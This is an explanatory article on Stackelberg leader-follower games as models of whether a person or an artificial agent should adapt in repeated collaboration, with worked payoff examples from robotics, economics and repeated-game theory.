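# Leader-Follower (Stackelberg) Models of Whether the Human or the Agent Should Adapt

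## The leader-follower model and the question it answers

A leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game, describes two decision-makers who act in order. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower observes it and adapts. Economists devised the model for competing firms, and researchers in robotics and machine learning now apply it to a person and an artificial agent (a robot or a piece of software) that work together repeatedly. Such a pair often has several good ways to do a task, each of which works only if both partners use it. One partner therefore has to adjust to the other, and researchers can use the model to calculate the outcome when the human adjusts and when the agent does.

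*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a mobile robot carrying a table through a door. The robot can go through facing the door or facing away from it. The job goes better when the robot faces the door, because only then does its forward sensor have a clear view of the doorway, but a newcomer unaware of the sensor may prefer the other way. While the two pull in different directions, the table does not move. The table gets through whichever of them gives way, though the result is better if the person does. But a robot that always insists may lose the person's trust, and people may then stop using it.

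### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists describe such a situation with a payoff matrix, a table that lists how good each combination of choices is for each partner. The agent's payoff is the quantity its designers set it to maximise. The numbers below are illustrative. The human picks the row, the robot picks the column, and the human's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Robot: A | Robot: B |
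|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Human: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both partners always receive the same payoff here, so this is a common-payoff game. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In this game, that means matching the other player's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Carrying the table the A way together is an equilibrium, and so is carrying it the B way together, even though B is worse for both. In a third equilibrium, each partner picks A at random one time in three and B otherwise, so they often clash and each averages only two thirds of a point.

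Shared interests therefore do not determine what the pair will do. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) likewise point out in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that most real tasks have several equilibria, and that nobody can predict which one the partners will choose unless they have some way to signal. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and the workable arrangements the pair must choose from are called conventions.

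Suppose now that each partner would rather face the door than walk through it backwards.

| | Robot: A | Robot: B |
|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Human: B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In this mixed-motive game, the partners still gain from coordinating, but they rank the outcomes differently. Both conventions yield three points in total and differ only in who gets the larger share.

### The Stackelberg game

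Let one partner now choose first, in full view of the other. Write x for the leader's choice and y for the follower's, and u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) for their payoffs. The follower's best response to x is

BR(x) = the y that maximises u_F(x, y),

and the leader chooses the x that maximises u_L(x, BR(x)). The leader's best commitment together with the follower's response to it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The difference from a Nash equilibrium lies in what the leader holds fixed. A player in a simultaneous game takes the other's choice as given, whereas a leader counts on that choice changing with its own.

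In the mixed-motive table game, a human leader knows that the robot will match either choice, compares payoffs of 1 and 2, and commits to B. A robot leader reasons the same way and commits to A. In the common-payoff game, either leader commits to A.

In both table games the leader only picks among outcomes that were already Nash equilibria. Commitment can also produce an outcome that simultaneous play rules out, as in a small game that Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses:

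| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does. If both players choose at the same time, the column player expects Up and chooses Left, and both get 1. If the row player can commit to Down beforehand, the column player does better with Right, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. The leader therefore gains by committing to an action that seems worse for it in every column.

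### When the follower is indifferent

The formula assumes that the follower has a single best response. When several replies serve the follower equally well, the leader's payoff may depend on which one the follower picks. Modellers then assume that the follower breaks ties either in the leader's favour (the strong rule) or against the leader (the weak rule). Suppose one commitment leaves the follower indifferent between a reply worth 3 to the leader and a reply worth 0, while another has a single best response worth 2 to the leader. A leader who plans by the strong rule makes the first commitment, and one who plans by the weak rule makes the second.

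Most work adopts the strong rule, for two reasons. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that a weak equilibrium may not exist once the leader can randomise. Also, a leader can often get an indifferent follower to make the choice the leader prefers by changing the plan slightly. Guo and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, a defender commits to a patrol schedule, an attacker then picks a target, and only certain patrol routes are possible. Under the strong rule, the defender's payoff would be −1/3, but no small change to the schedule leads the attacker to pick the target the defender prefers, and the best payoff the defender can get with such changes is close to −2/3. With a quite different schedule, the defender can get nearly −1/2.

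How the follower breaks ties does not matter in a common-payoff game, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader. For games where interests differ, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a definite action, with no tie that could hurt the leader, or a randomised one, with such a tie. But payoffs in real tasks are not drawn at random. A person may not care which of two replies to give, and an agent that relies on the strong rule then depends on luck or the person's goodwill.

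### Origins

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the model in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, a book on market structure. In his duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and extra output from either lowers the price for both. Suppose the price starts 4,000 above unit cost and falls by one with each unit sold. Firms that choose at the same time make about 1,333 units each and earn about 1.78 million apiece. If one firm can fix its output first, it makes 2,000 units and earns two million, while its rival's best response is to make 1,000 and earn one million. Once the rival has chosen 1,000, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 1,500, but a rival that expected the cut would have produced more than 1,000. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied this logic of self-binding beyond markets. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences'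 *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), Schelling showed that a party can gain strength "by overtly worsening its own options", and Reinhard Selten later formalised these ideas about threats and self-limitation. Schelling also studied how people coordinate their behaviour.

### The leader is the partner who does not adapt

In a Stackelberg game, the leader is the partner who keeps a fixed strategy, and the follower is the one who adapts to it. Saying that the agent should adapt therefore means that the human should lead. The leader need not be the more active or more intelligent partner, as the everyday sense of the word might suggest. An assistant that studies its user's habits and adapts to them is a follower, however sophisticated its learning. A person can lead without thinking about it, just by never changing a routine.

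Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, translates the roles into machine learning terms. The leader corresponds to the slow outer loop of a training process, and the follower to the fast inner loop, which settles before the outer loop updates again. A credible commitment corresponds to frozen weights, meaning model parameters that no longer change. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has also chosen its commitment by anticipating the follower's response. A partner who is merely stubborn may be committed to something that serves neither side.

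In the human-led game, the human commits and the agent adapts. The agent-led game reverses these roles. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller that computes the automated car's action as leader when a binary setting is 1 and as follower when it is 0, with the strong rule for ties. Labels in robotics do not always match these terms. In the "leader-assistant" model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot learns what the human prefers and does it, which is human-led. In one model from their "equal partners" work, the human best-responds to the robot's last action and the robot plans around that response, which amounts to an agent-led game. They also build robots that first estimate how willing a person is to adapt and give way to people who are unwilling, so neither partner is purely a leader or a follower.

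A leader can commit to an action or to a policy, a rule that fixes what it will do in reply to whatever the partner does. The second option is far more powerful, and a game from Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, shows by how much. A person chooses a number h, a machine chooses a number m, and each has a cost to keep low. The machine's cost is ½m² − hm + h², which reaches its minimum of zero at h = m = 0. The human's best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15. Their cost functions then give these results:

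- In the Nash equilibrium, h and m are both −0.2, and the machine's cost is 0.02.
- If the machine commits to one action, its best choice is m = −0.08. The human replies with h = −0.16, and the machine's cost falls to 0.016.
- If the machine commits to the policy m = (5/11)h, the human knows or learns that m will move along with h. The human's cheapest choice is then h = 0, and the machine's cost is zero.

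Game theorists call the game with a policy commitment a reverse Stackelberg game. It complicates the question of who adapts. The machine in the last case reacts to every movement of the human's hand, but it still leads because its rule stays fixed and the human adapts to that rule. A machine with a fixed rule can also be the follower. For example, the policy m = h is the machine's best response to every h, so if the machine commits to it, the pair ends at the human-led equilibrium, where h and m are both 0.2.

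### Three assumptions

Everything so far assumes that the follower sees the commitment, the leader cannot revoke it, and the follower best-responds. Experiments with people cast doubt on each assumption.

According to Garrido-Merchán, a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy. This observation can be indirect. In the experiments of Chasnov and colleagues, participants could not see the machine's choices, only their own cost, shown as the height of a bar on a screen. They could still discover the machine's rule by moving and watching how the bar changed.

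Conitzer points out that the row player in the Up-and-Down game gains nothing by simply announcing Down, because the announcement can be revoked. If the column player believed it and went Right, the row player could switch to Up and collect 3 instead of 2, so the column player does not believe it and goes Left. In the table games, by contrast, a partner who announces A and is believed has no reason to do anything else, so a weak commitment may be enough.

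The best-response assumption is most doubtful when the follower is a person. A common way to relax it is quantal response, in which the follower picks each reply y with a probability proportional to exp(λ · u_F(x, y)), where λ measures the follower's rationality. Better replies are then likelier but not certain. As *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) notes, a follower with λ = 0 ignores the leader, and the response approaches an exact best response as λ grows. In the common-payoff table game, if the leader has committed to A, a follower with λ = 1 goes along about 88 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 0 does so half the time. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) take a more cautious approach, in which the leader prepares for the reply that would harm it most among all those that give the follower a payoff within a small amount δ of its best. The table-carrying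 study uses a simpler measure, the probability α that a person switches to the robot's way after seeing it. The best-response model corresponds to α = 1 whenever the robot's way is the better one to join, and a robot that plans on α = 1 will stand in the doorway for a long time if its partner's α is 0.

### Kinds of evidence

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that, under its assumptions, a leader who may randomise does at least as well as in simultaneous play. A mathematical derivation cannot establish that a real person, such as a tired warehouse worker, satisfies those assumptions.

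Simulations let researchers drop an assumption and observe the result over thousands of rounds. In *NestRL* (2026), two trained agents had to settle on the same recipe, and the order in which they committed could be read from the logs. In one set of teams, the success rate was 88.7 per cent when a particular agent committed first and 83.1 per cent when it followed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Both partners were software, so the result is evidence about how learning agents coordinate and only indirectly about people.

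In laboratory experiments between people, the followers are real and the experimenter controls both the payoffs and the order of moves. But people may treat one another with a fairness or resentment that they would not extend to a machine. Experiments that pair people with machines avoid this problem. Chasnov and colleagues ran three, with 20 participants each, and could compare behaviour with exact numerical predictions because they had set the payoffs themselves. However, the participants had little at stake in the task, which was to shrink a bar on a screen.

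Robot studies add what a payoff matrix leaves out, above all trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 69 people do the table task online by video playback, recorded whether they adapted to the robot, and asked how much they trusted it. The payoffs in such studies are the researchers' guess at what participants care about. On the road, the stakes are real and the drivers are not recruited participants, but their payoffs are unknown and the manufacturer decides how readily an automated car yields. Traffic data can show who gives way to whom much more reliably than why.

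## Theory: how one partner's commitment settles the choice of convention when interests are shared

In a common-payoff game, a commitment by either partner is enough to reach the best outcome. To prove this, let u(x, y) be the shared payoff when the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, and let (x\*, y\*) be a pair of choices that yields the highest payoff, u\*.

Suppose the leader commits to x\*. The reply y\* would yield u\*, and no reply can yield more, so every best response to x\* yields exactly u\*. The leader can therefore guarantee u\*. Since no outcome is worth more, any optimal commitment also yields u\* for both partners. The same argument holds if the partners swap roles.

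Take a game in which A is the better of two conventions. Each cell holds the payoff that both partners receive.

| | Agent: A | Agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 10 | 0 |
| Human: B | 0 | 7 |

Like the common-payoff table game, this one has three Nash equilibria if the partners choose at the same time. One is worth 10, one is worth 7, and in the third both partners randomise. In that third equilibrium, each picks A with probability 7/17, which leaves the other indifferent because 10 × 7/17 equals 7 × 10/17, and the pair averages 70/17, or about 4.1. Sensible partners can end up at 7, since anyone who thinks the other will choose B with a probability above 10/17 (about 59 per cent) does best to choose B as well. A leader removes this uncertainty, because once the human has visibly committed to A, the agent only has to compare 10 with 0.

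The proof assumes known payoffs, an observed commitment and a follower who best-responds. A leader who mixes up the two payoffs commits to B, and the pair gets 7, so it matters who leads when the partners know different things. If the follower is sure to match B but matches A only half the time, committing to A is worth 5 on average, compared with 7 for B. In this game, committing to A is better only if the follower matches it more than 70 per cent of the time.

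Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions about the leader's advantage do not hold with three or more players. One reason is that the followers may still have to coordinate with each other, as when one person leads two robots.

According to the model, when a single human works with a single agent, one of them should lead. Either can lead equally well, because the human-led and agent-led games both have a value of 10.

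### Choosing who leads

That indifference can cause trouble. Suppose a person files documents by date and a software assistant files them by client. Each partner can insist on its own system or yield to the other's. The shared payoff is 1 if they end up with the same system, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise.

| | Agent: insist | Agent: yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human: insist | 0 | 1 |
| Human: yield | 1 | 0 |

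The human and the agent end up with the same convention only if exactly one of them switches. If neither switches, they still disagree, and if both do, they trade conventions and disagree again, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. In the human-led arrangement the agent switches, and in the agent-led arrangement the human does. Choosing who leads is therefore also a coordination game, and its two matching equilibria are equally good.

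If each partner yields with the same probability p, independently of the other, they match with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most one half, reached when both toss a fair coin. Two copies of the same program with nothing to tell them apart can therefore do no better in a single attempt. If they toss fair coins again after each failure, they fail once on average before they first succeed, and only one pair in eight fails three times in a row.

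Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied repeated games in which the players have identical preferences but do not know how their partner will choose among several equilibria. In some of their examples, the players rely on precedent. Once they have coordinated, both use that success to decide what to do next. Real players may not learn optimally. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the mental demands of the task and the information that players received. Irrelevant information and complexity could hinder learning, and players did not always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

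Unlike two identical programs, a human and an agent can tell themselves apart, so any rule that both know, such as "the software gives way", solves the problem at the first attempt. The designer can fix the agent's half of the rule in advance, but the person still has to know the rule. If the agent is built to yield and the person yields too, they end up mismatched. The same happens if the agent is built to insist and the person expects it to give way. When interests are shared and the conventions are equally good, the agent's predictability matters more than which role it takes.

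### Meeting halfway

Some conventions lie on a scale, and then both partners can adapt. Suppose a person likes to carry a table at a height of 100 centimetres and a robot is set to carry it at 80. They need the same height, but any height between the two will do. Let D be the gap, h the distance the human moves and a the distance the agent moves, so that h + a = D. Suppose also that switching costs grow with the square of the distance, at rates c_H for the human and c_A for the agent. The pair then wants to minimise

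c_H h² + c_A (D − h)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives c_H h = c_A (D − h), which means that one further centimetre would cost either partner the same. The cheapest split therefore has the human move

h = D · c_A / (c_H + c_A).

If adapting is three times as costly for the human (c_H = 3c_A), the human moves a quarter of the gap. In the example, the person lowers the table by 5 centimetres, the robot raises it by 15, and they carry it at 95 centimetres. The table below compares the cost of this split with that of others, in units of c_A D².

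| Who moves | Human's cost | Agent's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves the whole way | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each moves half the way | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Agent moves the whole way | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Human moves a quarter, agent the rest | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

An even split has exactly the same total cost as leaving all the adapting to the robot. The best split has a lower total cost because each partner's cost grows with the square of the distance moved, so each centimetre adds more than the one before. If every centimetre added the same amount, the partner with the lower cost per centimetre should make the whole move.

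A leader is useful even here. If both partners adjust towards each other without a plan, they may stop short or overshoot, and if each moves the full distance they swap heights. A human leader who cares about the total cost can lower the table by 5 centimetres and stop, and the robot then closes the remaining gap. A leader who counted only its own cost would not move at all, but the partners' payoffs would then differ.

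When conventions are discrete, a partner gains nothing by moving halfway between them. A document filed half by date and half by client, for example, is hard to find under either system. Partners who disagree about several separate conventions can still compromise by dividing the switches between them. If they differ on eight, the human might switch on two and the agent on the other six, but exactly one of them must switch on each.

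### Taking turns in repeated play

The proof assumes that the leader can never take the commitment back. Partners who work together for months can usually change their minds, and repetition alone cannot replace commitment. Aumann and Sorin (1989) point out in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* that in a game with one equilibrium worth 2 to both players and another worth 1, the worse equilibrium survives any amount of repetition. A player who expects the other to play the worse equilibrium in every round does best to play it too. The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, is even more discouraging because it holds that patient players can sustain almost any average payoff above the minimum that each could secure against a hostile partner.

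The picture changes if the partners take turns. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, analysed a game in which one player can revise its choice in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and a choice stays in force until its owner's next turn. They proved that if payoffs are identical and the players are patient enough, every equilibrium gives the pair the highest payoff or something arbitrarily close to it. (The equilibria here are perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best response after every possible history.)

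For example, suppose the pair is stuck on B in the game with payoffs 10 and 7, and it is the human's turn. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a partner gives to the next round relative to the present one. If the human switches to A, the pair gets nothing this round. At its next turn the agent sees A and switches too, and the pair gets 10 from then on. The weighted average payoff per round is 10δ for switching and 7 for staying on B forever, so the human switches if δ is above 0.7. Ignoring the weights, the pair loses 7 in the first round and gains 3 in each later round, so after three rounds at A it has gained more than it lost.

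This reasoning holds only if the agent joins the human at A and both stay there. Lagunoff and Matsui show that when payoffs are identical, neither partner can prevent this by threatening to punish the other for choosing A. A player would accept the immediate loss from leaving the best outcome only to avoid a larger loss later. But the partner who inflicted that larger loss would suffer it equally, and so would inflict it only to avoid a still larger one. The chain would require losses that grow without limit, which is impossible because the game's payoffs are bounded.

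Taking turns makes each partner the leader briefly, because whoever has just moved is bound until the other has replied, so nobody has to assign the roles. If the pair is stuck on B, the first partner to get a turn switches to A and the other follows. If the partners are using different conventions that are equally good, the first to get a turn is instead the follower, switching to match the other, who then stays put.

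Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to randomly timed turns, provided no two players ever move at once. That condition is hard to meet when a person and a robot are pushing a table together. A designer could come closer to meeting it by having the robot hold its direction long enough for the person to see it and respond.

The requirement of identical payoffs is harder to meet. Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proved that the folk theorem holds under staggered moves if everyone gets a turn within some bounded number of rounds and no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that differ only by scale and an added constant. If the agent's payoff at (B, B) alone changes from 7 to 7.1, A is still best for both partners, but sufficiently patient partners can now stay on B forever in equilibrium, or do worse, with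 averages down to a little over 4. Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, puts the two results in one framework. In an example with a shared payoff of 3, 2, 1 or 0, patient partners can average only about 2 in equilibrium when they move at the same time, whereas alternating moves guarantee them 3.

Yoon's theorem proves that bad equilibria exist but does not show that anyone would end up in one. In the proof, the players punish whoever deviates for a set number of rounds, and lengthen the punishment if the offender deviates again before they have all had a turn to begin it. A person and a household robot seem unlikely to keep up such an elaborate scheme over a disagreement worth a tenth of a point. But the tiny change in payoffs removes the guarantee, and an agent's payoff, which its designers chose, will seldom match a person's exactly.

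Two results recover part of the guarantee for common-interest games, in which one outcome is best for both players but their payoffs may otherwise differ. The first, from Lagunoff and Matsui, concerns moderately patient players. Very impatient players never leave a bad convention because they will not give up a round's payoff to change it, and very patient players can sustain elaborate punishments. Between these extremes, there can be a range of patience in which the best outcome is the only one. Their condition compares the second-highest payoff with the highest and the lowest, and the game with payoffs 10, 7 and 0 does not meet it. If the second-highest payoff were 3 instead of 7, the condition would guarantee the best outcome for δ between 0.3 and about 0.51.

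The second result relies on a deadline. In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) let two players prepare their actions in advance. Each player gets chances to revise at separate, random times and sees what the other has prepared, but only the actions in place at the deadline count. Similarly, when two people carry a table towards a door, only the way they face on arrival matters. If the preparation phase is long enough, the players almost certainly finish at the outcome that is best for both. Working backwards from the deadline shows why. Near the end, a player whose partner has prepared the best action does best to match it, and no time remains for punishment. Earlier on, each player can therefore prepare the best action and count on the other to follow.

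This works even when trying for the best outcome looks risky. In one example, both players get 2 if they choose the better action and 1 if they choose the safe one, but a player who chooses the better action alone gets −10. If they choose simultaneously, a player should risk the better action only if the other is more than 11/12 likely to choose it. With staggered revisions, the risk is that the partner gets no chance to respond before the deadline. If such chances come once a minute on average and five minutes remain, the probability of this is below one per cent. The guarantee no longer holds if the players revise at the same moments or cannot see each other's preparations. With three or more players, it also requires their preferences to be similar enough.

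### A reputation for not adapting

A partner who is free to change may also come to lead by never changing. In the model of Aumann and Sorin, two players with a common interest meet many times. Each is nearly sure that the other is rational, but sees a small probability that the other is an automaton following a fixed rule. The players don't know which rule it would follow, but they know it would depend only on its partner's last few moves. Aumann and Sorin prove that every equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation) then gives both players nearly the best payoff.

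To see why, suppose the pair were in an equilibrium at B. The human could start choosing A in every round. The agent would conclude that it was facing an automaton, try a few replies to learn which one, find that it always chooses A, and switch to A for good. The human would gain by doing this, so staying at B was not an equilibrium. The same argument works with the roles reversed. The assumption that a player would take its partner for an automaton is then quite realistic, because people have good reason to suspect that software follows a fixed rule.

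The theorem needs every one of its conditions, and Aumann and Sorin supply counterexamples:

- **Short memory.** Imagine an automaton that invites its partner to the best convention and then, once the partner has joined, chooses an action worth nothing to either of them for ever after. A partner who thinks this likely enough will refuse the invitation, and in their example the pair stays at 2 when it could have had 3.
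- **No randomising.** Even in a game where only one pair of actions pays anything at all, the players can randomise in equilibrium and average about three quarters of what is available. Other such equilibria bring them close to zero.
- **A common interest.** When the players prefer different conventions, each can pretend to be an automaton that insists on its own favourite, and the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

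Later work examined which automata the players must consider possible for a good outcome to be guaranteed. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000) shows that the possibility of a friendly type, one that always cooperates in the end, is not enough, at least when players care only about their long-run average payoff. For every friendly type there could be a nasty double that behaves identically until its partner leaves the bad convention, and then punishes forever. If the partner thinks the double is much more likely than the friendly type, no amount of friendly behaviour will make it safe to try A. The possibility of a harsh type does guarantee a good outcome. This type plays its part in the best outcome and punishes its partner for each failure to do the same, for longer each time. Few designers would want a household robot to behave this way. The proof fails when both partners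 discount the future equally, and Evans and Thomas leave that case open.

When both players discount future payoffs equally, a reputation for choosing the best action may be worth very little. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, consider a player who might be committed to that action. As both players become very patient and the probability of commitment becomes very small, there are equilibria in which this player gets hardly more than a hostile partner would allow.

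Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, explain what sustains such an equilibrium. Suppose the agent might be committed to A. For a long time the human chooses B, and the agent nearly always chooses A but occasionally deviates. If the human tries A in a round when the agent deviates, the agent reveals that it is not committed, and a phase that is bad for both follows. The human keeps choosing B for fear of this outcome. The agent is willing to keep deviating occasionally because it loses nothing by doing so while the human chooses B.

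The construction depends on the human and the agent moving at the same time. Atakan and Ekmekci therefore let the human choose first in each round and the agent respond after seeing the choice. If the human tries A, an agent that deviated would knowingly lose both a good round and its reputation, so it does not deviate, and the human can try A safely. As the players become patient, the player who might be committed gets close to the best payoff in every perfect equilibrium, provided that other kinds of automaton are unlikely enough. An agent that always does its part in the best convention can therefore persuade a person to adopt it, if the person can try it out and the agent sees the attempt before it acts.

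## Theory: what leadership does to the follower when interests differ

When two partners prefer different conventions, a commitment settles both which convention they use and who gets the one they prefer. The earlier mixed-motive table game has this structure, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Here is the game with higher payoffs, listing the human's first.

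| | Agent: A | Agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Human: B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Whether the follower gains from being led depends on what the pair would otherwise have done. If both choose at once, they may settle on A, on B, or on a mixed equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite three times in five. In the mixed equilibrium, they match less than half the time and average 1.2 each. If the human leads and commits to A, the agent also chooses A, so the human gets 3 and the agent gets 2. The agent does better than in the mixed equilibrium, but it would have got 3 by leading or if both had settled on B when choosing at once.

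Leadership can hurt the follower more in the game of chicken. Suppose a person and a robot meet at a narrow gap, and each can yield or insist on going first.

| | Robot: yield | Robot: insist |
|---|---|---|
| Human: yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Human: insist | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists half the time and gets an average payoff of 2. If the human leads, the human insists and gets 4, while the robot's best response is to yield and get 1. The total rises from 4 to 5 because the two never block each other, but the follower's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The highest total, 6, requires both to yield, and no equilibrium reaches it because either partner could gain by insisting instead.

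### The leader's guarantee

The leader's position is much safer. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved that in two-player games with finitely many actions, the leader's payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as what the same player gets in the Nash and correlated equilibria of simultaneous play. In a correlated equilibrium, both players take advice from a common source, such as a traffic light, and each does best to follow it as long as the other does.

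The leader can commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then one of its best responses, and if the follower plays it, the leader gets its equilibrium payoff. A different commitment may give the leader a higher payoff.

Chicken illustrates the argument for correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only the human insists, only the robot insists) and tells each partner only its own part. A robot told to yield knows that the human is equally likely to yield or insist, so its expected payoff is 2 whether it obeys or not. A robot told to insist knows that the human will yield, so it has no reason to disobey either. The same reasoning applies to the human, and each partner's average payoff is about 2.67.

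This average combines two cases for the human. Two times in three the robot is told to yield, and the human averages 3.5. The rest of the time the robot is told to insist, and the human gets 1. A human leader can avoid the worse case by committing to insist half the time, as the human does on average when the robot is told to yield. Yielding is then a best response for the robot, and the human gets 3.5. The same step works in every two-player game, because a player's payoff in a correlated equilibrium is always an average over the pieces of advice the other player might receive. In chicken the leader can do even better by insisting every time, which brings 4.

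If the human insists exactly half the time, though, the robot is indifferent between yielding and insisting, and if it insisted, the human would average only 0.5. The human can prevent this by insisting 51 per cent of the time. The robot then strictly prefers to yield, because yielding is worth 1.98 to it and insisting 1.96. Such small changes work in most games because any reply that ties for best against one commitment is the only best reply to some nearby commitment.

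The exceptions explain why the theorem compares sets of payoffs. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give this example:

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Leader: Down | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

After Down, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, while the leader prefers Left. But any chance of Up makes Right strictly better for the follower, so the leader cannot induce Left by slightly changing its plan. The leader can guarantee 2 by committing to Up, and may get as much as 3 by committing to Down if the follower chooses Left. By the theorem, the leader's lowest and highest payoffs from commitment are at least as high as its lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively.

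Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee can fail with two followers. Suppose a person commits to A or B, and two robots then each go left or right. After A, each robot gets 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise. After B, each gets 2 for going left and 0 for going right, whatever the other does. The person gets 2 from A if both robots go left and 0 otherwise, and always gets 1 from B.

If all three choose at once, the only equilibrium has the person at A and both robots on the left. The robots cannot settle on the right, because the person would switch to B and they would then go left. A person who has committed to A can no longer switch, so the robots may settle on the right and leave the person with nothing. A small change in the commitment would be enough to sway a single follower who is indifferent between two replies, but it would not sway these robots, because each strictly prefers to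 go right when the other does. To rule out both robots going right, the person must choose B more than a third of the time, and so gets less than 1.67, compared with 2 under simultaneous play.

The guarantee also requires a leader who can randomise. In hide-and-seek, a hider who commits to a definite place in full view of the seeker loses every time. A hider who commits only to probabilities does as well as in simultaneous play. Conitzer explains that in two-player games of pure conflict, the best randomised commitments are the equilibrium strategies. The seeker also does as well as in simultaneous play, so the follower is no worse off in games of pure conflict. When interests coincide, the follower gets the best possible payoff. No comparable theorem guarantees the follower's payoff in the games between these extremes.

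### Randomised commitments and the follower's share

Von Stengel and Zamir's quality game shows how a leader's ability to randomise can hurt the follower. In the original, a provider chooses high or low quality and a customer decides whether to buy. The same payoffs fit an agent that can work carefully or carelessly and a person who can rely on its work or do the job alone. The agent leads, and its payoff is listed first.

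| | Human: rely | Human: work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: careful | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Agent: careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns one point more from careless work than from careful work, whatever the person does, perhaps because its designers reward speed. When both choose at the same time, the person therefore expects careless work and does the job alone, and each gets 1 point. If the agent can commit to a definite action, it commits to careful work, the person relies on it, and each gets 2 points.

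An agent that can commit to a mixture does better. If it works carefully half the time, relying on it is worth 1 to the person on average, the same as working alone. If it works carefully slightly more often, the person strictly prefers to rely on it, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 while the person gets about 1. Committing to a mixture therefore removes the person's entire gain from the agent's leadership. Half of that gain goes to the agent and the other half is lost, since the total falls from 4 to 3.5.

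This assumes that the person knows how often the agent is careful but cannot tell whether it was careful this time. Conitzer distinguishes such a commitment from tossing a coin to decide what to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the result before responding, so the leader gains nothing from the toss. A person who could inspect each piece of work would rely on the careful pieces and redo the rest. The half-careful agent would then average 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by always being careful, so inspection would restore the outcome in which both get 2.

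Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, barring ties of the kind in the Up-and-Down example above, if the leader's best commitment is a single definite action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. A leader can therefore do better than in every Nash equilibrium only by randomising. But Bulinski and colleagues proved that the best randomised commitment typically leaves the follower indifferent between actions, so the leader's extra gain depends on a person who would do equally well by choosing something else.

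A cautious leader will therefore leave a margin, which benefits the follower. Suppose the person relies on the agent only if doing so is worth at least 0.2 more than working alone. The agent then has to be careful 60 per cent of the time, which gives the agent 2.4 and the person 1.2. The effect can be stronger under quantal response, in which the follower is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better reply. With the rationality parameter λ at 5, the agent's best commitment is to be careful about 79 per cent of the time. The agent then averages about 2.1 and the person about 1.5, compared with 1 for a perfectly rational follower.

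Erratic behaviour does not always help, however. At λ = 1 the person responds so weakly to the agent's record that the agent does best never to be careful. The person still relies on it about 27 per cent of the time and averages 0.73.

### How badly the follower can do

In the quality game, a rational person gets at least as much as in simultaneous play, but in other games the follower can get less. In the game from Conitzer's article, with the leader's payoff listed first, Up pays (1, 1) if the follower goes Left and (3, 0) if the follower goes Right, while Down pays (0, 0) and (2, 1). The follower gets 1 both in simultaneous play and when the leader commits to Down. If the leader can randomise, it chooses Down slightly more than half the time, and the follower still goes Right. The leader's payoff then approaches 2.5, and the follower's falls towards 0.5.

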